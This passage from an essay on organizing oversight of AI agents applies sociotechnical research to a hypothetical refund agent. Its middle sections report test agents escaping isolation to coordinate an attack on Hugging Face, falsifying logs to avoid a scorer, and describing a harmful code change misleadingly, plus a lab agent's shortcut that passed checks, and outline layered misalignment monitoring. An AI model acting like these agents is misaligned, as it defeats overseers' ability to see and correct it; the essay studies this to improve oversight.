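The remote team's limited authority also cannot fully explain the Brazilian trial's result. Critical Care Reviews reports that local staff accepted 74 percent of the 151,723 recommendations they received. Full authority could have changed the outcome of only the remaining quarter, although staff may have rejected some of the most important ones. The team also worked only on weekdays, and even then its rounds covered only 68 percent of the eligible patient-days.

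The trial is therefore decent evidence against relying on a distant expert who checks in once a day and gives advice. A company would copy that arrangement if its AI unit held a daily call with each team about its agent. Continuous monitoring with the power to act may work better, but the studies supporting it are weaker. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, a second Brazilian trial, compares several forms of remote care and may help to separate these explanations.

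### Perrow's dilemma

The hospital studies treat central oversight as an addition to local control, but the sociologist Charles Perrow thought the two conflict in some systems. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled.

In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can discuss it. People must respond at once in a way planned in advance, which Perrow thought required central control. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee. The people nearest the trouble have to investigate and improvise, which requires local control.

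| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable interactions | Most manufacturing, post offices: central or local control can work | Dams, railways: central control |
| Unexpected interactions | Universities, mines: local control | Nuclear and chemical plants: both needed, and they conflict |

Perrow classed mining as a loosely coupled system with unexpected interactions, which fits the success of the self-regulating group at the composite coal face. He saw no good way to organize a nuclear plant, where operators would have to follow prescribed steps immediately and also work out for themselves what was going on. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

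AI agents can fall almost anywhere in this table. An agent that prepares refunds for payment the next morning is loosely coupled to the bank account, and a clerk has all evening to review them. If ten agents pass results to one another within seconds and the last one issues the payment, the system is tightly coupled and may well interact in unexpected ways. But a company has more choice about coupling than a reactor operator does. It can hold payments for an hour or stop one agent from triggering another, which gives local people time to use what they know. Where the delay is unacceptable, it will probably need an automatic stop designed in advance.

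### Authority that moves

Another group of researchers answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations at sea, where even the lowest-ranking person on deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

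La Porte and Paula Consolini developed the point in a 1991 paper, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. In quiet periods these organizations follow the ordinary chain of command. When the pace rises, decisions pass to the people with the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank, and they return to the hierarchy when the pace slows. For some emergencies the crew follows roles fixed and rehearsed beforehand. The same organization can therefore switch between central and local control within a day, which Perrow's table doesn't allow for.

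Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, explained in 1987 how an organization can decentralize without chaos. People who have trained together and share the same assumptions will make similar decisions when nobody is directing them. In that sense, the organization first centralizes through training and can then decentralize.

The reply is only partly convincing. Researchers chose these organizations because they had good records, so the studies can't show how many others worked in the same way and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan documented a series of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons under a command that looked very reliable from outside. Carrier crews also practise constantly. A customer-service team that meets a serious agent failure twice a year won't know who should take over unless someone has decided this beforehand and the team has practised it.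 The right person to take over also depends on what went wrong with the agent.

Central rules needn't weaken a local team. In *Structure and Learning in Self-Managed Teams* (2010), Stuart Bunderson and Peter Boumgarden studied self-managed production teams at a large high-technology company. Teams with clearer specialization, more written procedures and a clearer hierarchy did more to learn and improve. People have less to argue about when they know who is responsible for what, and members of these teams had fewer conflicts. They also shared more information and felt safer speaking up.

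The study examined structure within teams that had stable tasks. It didn't test a central unit that overruled those teams, but it weakens the idea that local control works best when everyone is left to work things out for themselves. A central unit could give each team a standard procedure for reporting agent faults and require it to name the person who may stop the agent, while leaving decisions to the team.

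### What someone watching one agent could have seen

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

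A local overseer closely watching one of these agents, with access to its written reasoning, might have recognized the problem immediately. The agents were supposed to be isolated, yet one wrote, "We've found other agents!"

Looking at a single agent's run would have revealed much less about what was going on. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up and passed on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that investigators traced, nine had at some point received work that led back to the coordinator. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Seen alone, such an agent's run might have looked like an ordinary failure. Agents had plenty of innocent reasons to fail, because OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks.

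The observer would also have needed luck, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and most had nothing to do with the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during that period soon joined. The observer's warning would have had to reach someone who could stop all of them, probably within hours.

This is weaker evidence for central monitoring than it looks, because OpenAI already ran all the agents and held their records, yet did not know that they were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Central access to the records of 1,200 agents is of little use until a person or a program compares them. The investigators needed AI models to get through more than a thousand transcripts.

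The investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so we can only infer what a better monitor would have caught. The setting was also unusual, because most of the activity came from an unreleased model, which the report calls "highly persistent", working on hacking tasks. A company's refund agents are far less likely to organize an attack. But when agents from different teams can read and write in the same place, they can affect each other in ways that none of those teams is watching for.

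### What OpenAI now monitors centrally

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. At the lowest layer, activation probes check a model's internal computations for warning signs. An AI reviewer comes next, followed by an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

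In this arrangement, software does nearly all the monitoring, and people handle the cases it passes on. This can cover far more agents than a human team could, but the people handling these cases depend on the earlier layers to catch problems. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the system as it stood on July 21, 2026. A central unit needs outside testing for the same reason a local team does, perhaps more urgently, because a gap at the centre leaves every team exposed.

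The one small piece of direct evidence on central and local detection is a reader's comment on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an earlier OpenAI post. According to the comment, the company's central monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, and other behaviour too. That favours central detection, although the commenter rightly calls it a low bar. Employees who happen to notice something while doing their jobs are not the same as trained local reviewers with time set aside. The comparison also leaves out anything that both the monitor and the employees missed.

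Most organizations couldn't build such a system. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually has no access to the model's internal computations and may see little of its reasoning. Its central unit can compare actions and results across teams, but it has to rely on the supplier to monitor the computations and reasoning it can't see.

### Faults that an agent may hide

The strongest objection to applying sociotechnical research to AI agents is that agents, unlike the coal seams in that research, can conceal things. An agent often writes the account of its own work, so a person who checks only that account may be relying on a false report.

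The July incident shows that agents, unlike rock, can adapt their behaviour to the inspection they expect. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, some entries were false, though all the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. The agents' reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read the records and disqualify them.

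The investigators' findings also limit the objection. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents also didn't tamper with their written reasoning, and often stated their intentions in it quite openly. One of the most severe cases of deceiving people was a harmful code change with a misleading description. A reviewer who read only the description could have approved the change, but reading the code would have given them at least a chance of noticing the harm.

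A central unit isn't always better placed to detect concealment. Local staff can compare an agent's account with facts the agent can't alter. If a refund agent records that a customer returned a lamp, someone in the warehouse can check whether the lamp is there. A central analyst with a thousand such records can't do that, but can compare them with the bank's figures or with logs stored out of the agents' reach. In July, agents changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators saw no case, up to July 13, of them editing the original source of the transcripts. Coordination between agents is much harder for a local team to discover, because the evidence is in other teams' records.

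So the objection undermines one assumption behind control at source, that the people nearest to a fault can see it. It doesn't weaken the case for letting them deal with a fault once somebody has found it, because they still know the customer and have to live with the result.

Whether an error is accidental or hidden hardly matters to a clerk checking one plausible refund, but it matters more over time. Accidental errors turn up in a random sample at about the rate they occur, while an agent that adapts to the checks may produce its errors mainly where nobody looks. An organization that measures its catch rate only on accidental errors will then overestimate how much it catches.

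## List what can go wrong and trace each fault to its source

An organization needs to know which faults an agent is likely to have, and where they start, before it can decide who should control them. It can find out with *variance analysis*, the method Trist described for listing variances, recording who controls them, and marking in a matrix which ones cause others.

### The pulp mill where the method began

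Trist traces the method to the Hunsfos pulp and paper mill in Norway, where an experiment in redesigning jobs began in 1964. The mill boiled, screened and bleached wood chips to make pulp for paper. The timber varied depending on how it had grown and how the suppliers had stored it. If the pulp department didn't correct for these differences, the papermakers could only downgrade the paper.

Engelstad's team worked with the mill's process technologists to draw up a matrix of such variances (Engelstad, 1969, *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*). They used it to find where each variance arose, and where further down the line somebody could notice, report or act on it. They also looked for clusters of connected variances, so that one group could deal with a whole cluster.

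One simple problem they found was that the screener did not get the laboratory's test sheets, which showed how clean the pulp was. Laboratory workers made the sheets about an hour after the screening of a new batch began. The screener could read them and could have used them to adjust the process while the batch was still running, but the laboratory sent them to the foreman, who was often away from his office, and to supervisors in other departments.

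The average weekly quality bonus, which tracked the quality of the pulp, rose by 45 percent in the second half-year of the experiment and then settled at 24 percent above its starting level. Contacts between operators rose by 70 percent. But the mill had also trained operators for several jobs and started paying them for quality. When a listener asked about the Hawthorne effect, Engelstad said he had done nothing to avoid it. The results therefore support the programme as a whole, but they can't show how much the matrix contributed.

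Later evidence has the same weakness. In *Macroergonomics*, Kleiner (2006) quotes improvements of 60 to 90 percent from redesigns of whole work systems. He teaches a ten-step descendant of the method in this field, but the figures cover everything the redesigns changed, so they don't isolate the method's effect. Variance analysis is best treated as an orderly way of asking questions, since its effect on performance is unknown.

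### Divide the work and list the faults

A hypothetical retailer has 40 customer-service teams. Each team uses the same refund agent on 500 cases a day, or 20,000 across the retailer, and has one person who reviews the agent's decisions. A reviewer who tried to read all 500 cases would have less than a minute for each. Head office writes the agent's common instructions, and each team adds its own for the products it handles. The agent wrongly approves ten refunds a day in each team, or 400 across the retailer.

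The analysts first divide the work into stages, based on how the work proceeds rather than on the organization chart. Kleiner calls these stages "unit operations" and looks for natural breaks, such as a point where the material changes form or moves. In refund work the material is information. A customer's message becomes a case file, then a decision, then a payment, and finally a closed record. Somebody has to write the instructions before any of this, so there are five stages.

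The next step is to list the faults that can occur at each stage, and the list can get long. A worked example in *Macroergonomic Analysis and Design for Improved Safety and Quality Performance* (Kleiner, 1999) has 35 variances, or faults, in ten stages, from the written order that starts the work to the formation of a team to manage the mission. Each entry should be specific enough to recognise in a real case. "Wrong refund" is too vague because it could describe many of the faults on the list.

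The list should include people's faults as well as the agent's. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a related analysis to software developers who work with a coding agent, and begins with the developer. Some developers define the task well and set explicit limits, while others write a few vague words and leave out the security requirements. The analysis also covers whether each output arrives on time. This is easy to forget, but a correct refund that arrives six weeks late is still a fault.

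### Mark which faults cause others

The matrix below shows six faults from what would be a much longer list. Each fault has a row and a column, arranged in the order the work happens. A cross means the fault in the column can cause the fault in the row.

| Fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions don't cover late delivery | – | | | | | |
| 2. Case file contains wrong information | | – | | | | |
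| 3. Agent misreads the customer's message | | | – | | | |
| 4. Agent approves a refund the customer has no right to | × | × | × | – | | |
| 5. Retailer pays the same refund twice | | | × | | – | |
| 6. Closed record gives the wrong reason | | × | × | × | | – |

Column 3 shows that a misread message can cause three other faults. For example, if a customer asks where her refund is and the agent takes this for a new request, the retailer pays her again. Row 4 shows that an unjustified refund can have three causes. A reviewer who cancels such refunds deals with fault 4 but leaves faults 1, 2 and 3 in place, so he or she will have about ten more to cancel the next day.

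To learn more, the team has to examine actual cases. Suppose it finds that five of its ten wrong refunds came from the gap in the instructions, three from wrong information in the case file and two from misread messages. It now knows that one missing paragraph about late delivery causes half of its wrong refunds.

### Pick the few that matter most

A fault can be "key" because it does a lot of damage directly or because it causes many other faults. Kleiner expects only 10 to 20 percent of the list to qualify, or four to seven of his 35 variances. This is a rule of thumb, and an organization shouldn't drop a dangerous fault to stay within it. Analysts can also rate each fault's severity, which helps with faults that are rare but damaging.

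Counting faults in only one team can mislead. Suppose the payment tool pays twice in one case in a thousand. A single team sees this every other day and probably treats it as an odd accident, but across the retailer it happens 20 times a day. The teams should make their own lists, because they know their cases, but somebody also has to add up the lists.

The retailer should focus its controls on faults 1, 2, 3 and 5. Fault 4 mostly results from these, but counting it still helps show whether things are improving. Fault 6 does little harm by itself, but a record that gives a wrong but plausible reason makes an unjustified refund harder to find. The matrix shows only which faults cause others, so the analysts need to note separately any fault that hides another.

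### Record who controls each fault

The last step is to make a control table for the key faults. For each fault, the table lists what happens now, even if that is embarrassing, and what the person who corrects the fault would need in order to correct it better.

| Fault | Where it arises | Who notices it, and when | Who corrects it now | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gap in the instructions | The team's own instructions | Reviewer, before payment | Reviewer, by cancelling refunds one at a time | Permission to edit the instructions and test the change |
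| 2. Wrong case file | The team's clerks, who take delivery dates by phone | Reviewer, if a date looks odd | Clerk, when the reviewer asks | The courier's tracking data beside the date |
| 3. Misread message | The supplier's model | Customer, who complains | Reviewer, by reopening the case | The original message beside the agent's summary, and somewhere to report repeated errors |
| 5. Double payment | The payment tool, which a central unit runs | Finance, at the end of the month | Finance, by reclaiming the money | A daily list of double payments, and a contact who can change the tool |

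In the first row, the reviewer sees the same gap five times a day and isn't allowed to close it. The last row resembles the test sheets at Hunsfos because the central unit could add a check for earlier payments, but only finance learns about the double payments, weeks later. None of the four entries in the final column includes a second reviewer, though many managers would probably have suggested one first.

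The people named in the table should check it. Kleiner recommends comparing the role that the table gives people with the role they think they have. Here, nobody compares delivery dates with the courier's data, but the clerks might assume that the agent does, and head office might assume that the clerks do.

The analysts should also be careful about entering another AI model in the third column. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that an AI reviewer of AI-written code may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. A second model could likewise misread the customer's message in the same way as the first.

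### What "source" means for an agent

In a pulp mill, a variance usually arises at some place in the building. An agent's decision has no such place, because several things contribute to it at once. Four possible sources are worth separating:

- The *instruction* is what people tell the agent to do, including any policy pages they give it to read.
- The *case data* are the facts about this customer and this order.
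- The *model* interprets the instruction and the data, and chooses what to do.
- The *tools and permissions* are the software through which the agent acts, and the limits on what it may do there.

It can be hard to tell which of these is responsible, because an agent can behave differently on two runs with the same visible input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on this variation, traces it to how the model generates text, as well as to the tools, the environment and the infrastructure that runs the model. Getting the right answer on a single rerun of a faulty case therefore proves very little.

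A better test is to run the case many times with payments switched off, then change one thing and repeat the runs. Suppose the agent approves a doubtful late-delivery refund in 14 of 20 runs. The team adds a sentence about late delivery to the instructions, and the agent now approves the refund in one of 20. The change prevents most of the faulty approvals, so the team can treat the instructions as a source of the fault.

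The old instruction may not be the only source of the fault. Even with that instruction, a more careful model might have asked a person what to do, and a limit on the agent's permissions might have stopped the payment. Looking for a single source can therefore start a pointless argument between the team, the central unit and the supplier, because each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the fault. It is more useful to ask where a change would prevent the fault and who can make that change.

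The local team usually controls the instruction and the case data, while a supplier or a central unit usually controls the model and the tools. In the invented retailer, the team writes the rules for its own products and its clerks enter the delivery dates, so eight of its ten wrong refunds start with something the team could change.

Control at source, the third of Cherns's principles, therefore supports local oversight only for some faults. Under it, the team should check for gaps in the team's instructions, but not for double payments. If the gap is in the common instructions, however, its source is head office, and 40 reviewers will each have to discover it. If the delivery dates come from a warehouse system, a fault in them starts in another department. Conversely, a team manager who sets the agent's spending limit controls one of its permissions locally.

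Engelstad also considered more than closeness. He wanted information and decisions at the lowest level with the necessary skill and responsibility. He accepted that specialization and centralization have benefits, but weighed them against delays, misunderstandings and the loss of interest among people who no longer control their own work. Some faults will still arise in one place when the skill to handle them is in another, and the organization has to choose which level handles them.

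### Criticisms of the method

Variance analysis was designed for continuous production, in which material moves through a fixed series of steps. Trist acknowledged this and mentioned a later variant for offices. Analysts have since used the method in healthcare as well as manufacturing, according to a review by Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015), *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*. But much office work goes back and forth between steps, and even the simple refund example doesn't fully fit a fixed series. When an agent closes a case with the wrong reason, that record is in the case file the next time the customer writes. Fault 6 then causes fault 2, which would put a cross in the empty upper half of the matrix. Analysts who look only for later consequences will miss it, and an agent that reads its own old notes could repeat the mistake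 for months.

Another complaint is that outside experts dominated the analysis. The Dutch company Philips set up more than 50 experiments in work design, but the new practices hardly spread to other plants. De Sitter, den Hertog and Dankbaar (1997) argue in *From Complex Organizations with Simple Jobs to Simple Organizations with Complex Jobs* that this was partly because design experts had imposed general solutions on local problems and disregarded what local people knew, so the workers regarded neither the problems nor the solutions as their own. Inviting workers to meetings may not be enough, because taking part can widen the power gap when one side has nearly all the expertise. The Dutch researchers' answer was to teach workers how to design their own work.

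At Hunsfos, experts overlooked something a worker already knew. Trist says workers were in the group that diagnosed the mill's problems, but Engelstad mentions only technologists as his partners in building the matrix. His team discovered from old records that one of the four digesters, the vessels for boiling wood, was particularly good for a certain kind of wood. One of the boilermen had figured this out long before and kept it to himself. Similarly, a reviewer may know that the refund agent makes mistakes with gift cards but never have told anyone. A central unit that lists faults from logs alone might miss this.

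The most damaging criticism comes from De Sitter and colleagues, who complain that the classical approach never got beyond standard solutions such as the semi-autonomous group. If analysts recommend the same arrangement for a paper mill and an insurance office, the matrix may have had little influence on their recommendation. The standard solution didn't always last. Trist's research centre studied a very large organization that had formed 90 work teams over ten years, and only two still existed. Layoffs in a recession had broken up some of them, but a main reason was lack of support from the rest of the organization. With AI agents, "put a human in the loop" could easily become the new standard solution. An organization can guard against this by filling in the control table before it discusses solutions.

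### Pava's method for work without a fixed sequence

Calvin Pava, a student of Trist's who taught at Harvard Business School, thought the method needed rebuilding for non-routine office work. In research or management, people often can't say beforehand what the inputs and outputs will be. The steps don't follow a fixed order, problems don't run in one direction, and colleagues can't simply take over each other's jobs. According to Austrom and Ordowich's *North American Design of Nonroutine Work Systems (1980s–1990s)*, Pava proposed in 1983 to map *deliberations* instead of production stages. A deliberation is all the thinking and talking that people do to settle an unclear question, which can include formal meetings, hallway conversations and somebody working alone on the figures.

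The analysts begin with the organization's aims and then list the important topics that people have to settle. For each topic, they record the forums where people discuss it, who takes part, who ought to take part, and what information each person brings or takes away. They then identify the people who have to reach a compromise, a group Pava called a "discretionary coalition". Its members keep their different interests, and the membership changes with the topic, whereas an autonomous work group is a lasting team with a common goal.

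For the invented retailer, one topic would be what it owes a customer whose goods arrive late. The reviewers discuss this every day in a chat channel. Finance and the legal department discuss it at a monthly policy meeting, where finance wants lower costs and the lawyers want equal treatment. Neither the reviewers nor the person who edits the agent's common instructions attend that meeting. The matrix showed a gap in the instructions, and the map of deliberations shows its cause. The retailer has never settled the question, so nobody could have written the missing paragraph correctly. Bringing a reviewer and the editor into the monthly meeting would be a sensible first step.

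Ron Purser and colleagues later studied delays in corporate research and found that the variances in this work were mostly barriers to knowledge. People lacked knowledge they needed, didn't share or use what they had, or had no common frame of reference. In the retailer's case, the reviewers know which late deliveries cause trouble, but the people at the policy meeting never learn this.

The evidence for Pava's method is thin. In *Calvin Pava Sociotechnical Systems Design for the "Digital Coal Mines"*, Austrom and Ordowich (2018) recount his work with the customer-support unit of a fast-growing computer company, which reorganized into six regional teams. Customer satisfaction had improved significantly by the end of the first year. This is a single case without a comparison group, and the redesign again produced teams, although with only modest cross-training. Austrom and Ordowich know of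 few other documented uses and suspect that a shortage of practical tools and templates limited the method's adoption. They are also sympathetic to the method, since Ordowich used it in her own consulting.

An organization with AI agents will probably need both methods. Most refunds follow a sequence, and the matrix is a quick way to find the faults in it. But the agent has to do something with every case it receives, so it also makes hundreds of decisions a day on questions the organization hasn't settled. If a gap in the instructions keeps coming back after people have rewritten them, mapping who has and hasn't discussed the question is likely to be more useful than another matrix.

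## Choose the level at which each fault is controlled

A control table shows who deals with each fault today. Without a rule for deciding who should, each fault will probably stay with whoever noticed it first. The Dutch branch of sociotechnical research, led by the sociologist Ulbo de Sitter, uses the rule that each control should go to the lowest level that can exercise it.

### Design the work first, then assign control from the bottom up

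De Sitter and colleagues separate the *production structure* (how an organization groups and connects its tasks) from the *control structure* (who watches and corrects them). They design the production structure first, from the top down. They divide the work into parallel flows, one for each kind of product or customer, then cut each flow into segments with as few handovers as possible and form teams within the segments.

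The insurer Nationale Nederlanden, for example, used to have separate departments for fire, motor and travel insurance. After its redesign, regional teams handled every type of insurance for their own group of brokers. The drawback was that the insurer had to introduce "knowledge management" to preserve the specialist knowledge that the old departments had held.

Something can go wrong at each handover, and somebody has to control it, which is why the flow of work comes first. De Sitter and colleagues claim from experience that redesigning the flow settles up to 80 percent of the questions about control, though they cite no study for the figure. They warn against keeping a complicated flow of work and buying an expensive information system to control it, which brings little in return. A retailer could make this mistake by buying a monitoring dashboard for a refund process that runs through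 five departments. It might do better to send the strangest claims to one specialized team and leave ordinary returns to the agent.

The designers assign control only after that, this time from the bottom up. They identify the controls a whole team can hold and take those off the list. What remains goes to the next level, and so on to the top. Within each team, they repeat the procedure to find what one person can hold. De Sitter and colleagues call this "stepwise elimination". *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, by Grote, Waefler and colleagues, describes the same sequence and puts the design of information systems after it. An organization has to know who will control a fault before it can decide what information to give them.

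In this theory, a control is a cycle in which somebody observes the state of the work, judges it and chooses an action. When different departments handle these steps, information tends to arrive late or incomplete, so De Sitter and colleagues recommend "unity of time, place, and action". In their example from tobacco production, a self-managing team collected its own quality data, diagnosed problems, and decided whether to adjust the process or call for outside help.

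They describe several firms that became faster and more productive after such redesigns, but concede that more examples don't prove the approach valid, since other factors could explain each success. The theory also expects parallel flows to be largely independent. Forty teams that use the same AI agent are less independent than they look on the organization chart, because one change to the model affects all of them. Their organization will therefore probably place more controls at the top than a tobacco factory would.

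### When a team can hold a control

The rule needs a test of what a team "can hold". Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name four conditions for effective human oversight of AI agents:

- *Knowledge*: people understand what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation*: they can see and interpret what it does, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
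- *Control*: they can direct how it works, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding some actions.
- *Timely intervention*: they can pause, correct or reverse its work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. But Passi and Singh find that the companies building agents concentrate on intervention and sometimes control. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving people a usable account of what the agent has done.

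Passi and Singh studied these difficulties in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

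A central unit that compared only results would have passed this agent too. Finding the fault required observation (a record of the agent's steps) and knowledge of what the laboratory accepts as a proper method. People outside the laboratory are less likely to have that knowledge.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo first checked the labels by plotting the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. Such a plot makes some errors obvious, but not all. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. Ryo knew about this problem, but a biologist who rarely programs might not, while a software specialist who had never studied flies might check for it immediately.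 A single task can therefore contain one fault that a local expert would catch and another that a technical specialist would catch.

Access to records doesn't guarantee that anyone will observe what the agents did, either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Few teams have time to read that much about every case.

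The fieldwork shows what kinds of fault can slip through, but not how often people catch them. The people in this laboratory were also evaluating agents for their research, so an ordinary office team would probably notice less. Passi and Singh wrote the four conditions mainly for individual users. Applying them to levels of an organization goes beyond that purpose, although Passi and Singh also argue for oversight by users, teams and the organization.

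Here is how a local team at the invented retailer might do on the four key faults from its control table:

| Fault | Knowledge | Observation | Control | Timely intervention | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the team's own instructions | Yes | Yes | If it may edit them | Yes | Team |
| Wrong delivery date in the case file | Yes | If it sees the courier's data | Yes | Yes | Team |
| Misread message | For single cases | If it sees the original message | Not over the model | For single cases | Team corrects cases; central unit takes up the cause with the supplier |
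| Double payment | Little | No, finance sees it | No | No | Central unit |

In the first two rows, the team fails a condition today but would pass with a permission or a source of data that the retailer could easily supply. Moving these controls to head office would be a mistake. A team "can't hold" a control only if it would still fail with reasonable help. Otherwise almost every control would move to a higher level, because teams that have never had authority over an agent rarely have the means to exercise that authority.

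The misread message calls for control at two levels. The team can correct the individual case, but only the supplier can change the model, and one team's complaint may have little influence on the supplier. This split is consistent with the Dutch rule, because correcting a case and repairing the cause are separate controls.

Some faults may fail the test at every level. Grote and colleagues point out that designers who automate a process because people can't control it well enough may then give people the impossible job of supervising the automation in real time. An agent that completes hundreds of payments a minute puts its supervisor in that position, whether the supervisor works in customer service or at head office. The retailer would have to slow the agent down, build in an automatic stop or keep it away from payments.

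### What a higher catch rate is worth

The four conditions show whether a level can hold a control, but not how well. Often a team and a central unit could both do it, with different success and at different cost. A simple formula helps to compare them:

Expected daily loss = N × p × [(1 − d) × H + d × h] + C

- N is the number of cases a day.
- p is the share of cases that contain the fault.
- d is the catch rate of the check.
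- H is the loss from a fault that the check misses.
- h is the loss that remains when the check catches a fault, such as the time it takes to correct it.
- C is the daily cost of checking.

Suppose the retailer also has an agent that reads customers' letters. All figures here and below are invented. Each team receives 500 letters a day, and the agent misreads 2 percent of them, or ten. A missed misreading costs 40 euros and a caught one costs nothing. A reviewer in the team, who knows the products and the regular customers, catches 80 percent. A reviewer at head office catches 50 percent. Leaving out the cost of checking, each team's daily loss is:

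- Local review: 500 × 0.02 × [(1 − 0.8) × 40 + 0.8 × 0] = 80 euros
- Central review: 500 × 0.02 × [(1 − 0.5) × 40 + 0.5 × 0] = 200 euros

Local review saves 120 euros a day per team, so it is the better choice unless the checking itself costs at least 120 euros more than central checking. If a reviewer costs 250 euros a day and each team needs its own, the local total is 330 euros per team. If one reviewer at head office can cover two teams, checking costs each team 125 euros and the central total is 325. Central review is then five euros cheaper per team, although it misses far more faults.

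The catch rates matter most, and they could easily be reversed. If the misreadings came from a quirk of the model that specialists had learned to recognize, head office might catch 80 percent and the team 50 percent. No study has compared the two rates for AI agents, so an organization has to estimate its own.

The formula also treats p as fixed, which probably understates the benefit of local control. The machine operators whom Jackson and Wall studied reduced downtime by preventing faults. If the local reviewer also improves the agent's instructions and misreadings fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, the team's loss falls from 80 to 40 euros. A central reviewer who leaves the instructions alone would need a catch rate of 90 percent to match that.

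A loss of 40 euros every day and a loss of 10,000 euros once in 250 days give the same expected loss, but a small company might survive only the first. It shouldn't rely on expected loss alone for faults that could do irreparable damage.

### A fault too rare for one team to recognize

Now suppose an error in the model affects one case in 20,000 and costs 5,000 euros each time. A single occurrence looks like bad luck, and people recognize the pattern only after the third.

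One team handles 500 cases a day, so it sees the fault about once in 40 working days and needs about 120 working days to see it three times. The retailer's 40 teams together handle 20,000 cases a day, so the fault occurs about once a day across the company. By the time the one team has seen enough cases to understand what is happening, the fault has occurred about 120 times and the company has lost about 600,000 euros. Someone who sees all 40 teams' cases would see it three times in about three days, by which time the company has lost about 15,000 euros.

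The figure of 120 days is for any one team chosen beforehand. With 40 teams, one will usually see its third case much sooner, after about 22 days on average. If that team warned everyone else, the company would lose about 110,000 euros rather than 600,000. But that team has to know whom to warn, and the others have to believe they have the same problem.

All of this assumes that people notice each case when it happens. If they notice only half, every waiting time doubles, but the centre still has the same advantage. It loses that advantage if it can't tell that the cases belong together. For example, one team may write "customer paid wrong amount" and another "currency problem", and nobody will count them as the same fault.

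The two calculations seem to support opposite arrangements, because review by the team works better for letters and review at head office works better for the rare fault. A retailer that moved all review to head office because of the rare fault would save 585,000 euros over those 120 days, but it would lose an extra 120 euros a day on letters in each of 40 teams. Those losses would total 576,000 euros, almost the whole saving.

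### Share the information and leave the authority where it is

The retailer can keep its local reviewers' 80 percent catch rate and still recognize the rare fault on the third day. To recognize it that quickly, somebody has to see every team's cases, but that person doesn't have to review them or decide what happens to them. Each team can enter the faults it finds in a shared log, and that person can look for patterns across the entries.

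Giving the log's keeper authority to act would still save some time. Suppose the keeper can only send a warning, and the teams take another five days to respond. The company then suffers eight cases instead of three and loses 40,000 euros instead of 15,000. The extra 25,000 euros matters, but sharing information has already saved most of the 600,000 euros.

American aviation separated information from authority in this way after a disaster. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.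 That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily send in reports, and analysts remove the names and look for hazards. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. According to its *Program Outputs*, the system has "no direct operational authority of its own". It alerts the people who can correct a map or a procedure, and they decide what to do.

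This shows that a log without authority can last for 50 years and that other people will act on it. It doesn't show how many accidents the log has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. Voluntary reports also can't supply the p in the formula, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. A company can partly avoid this problem with AI agents, since software can record every action and log suspicious cases automatically.

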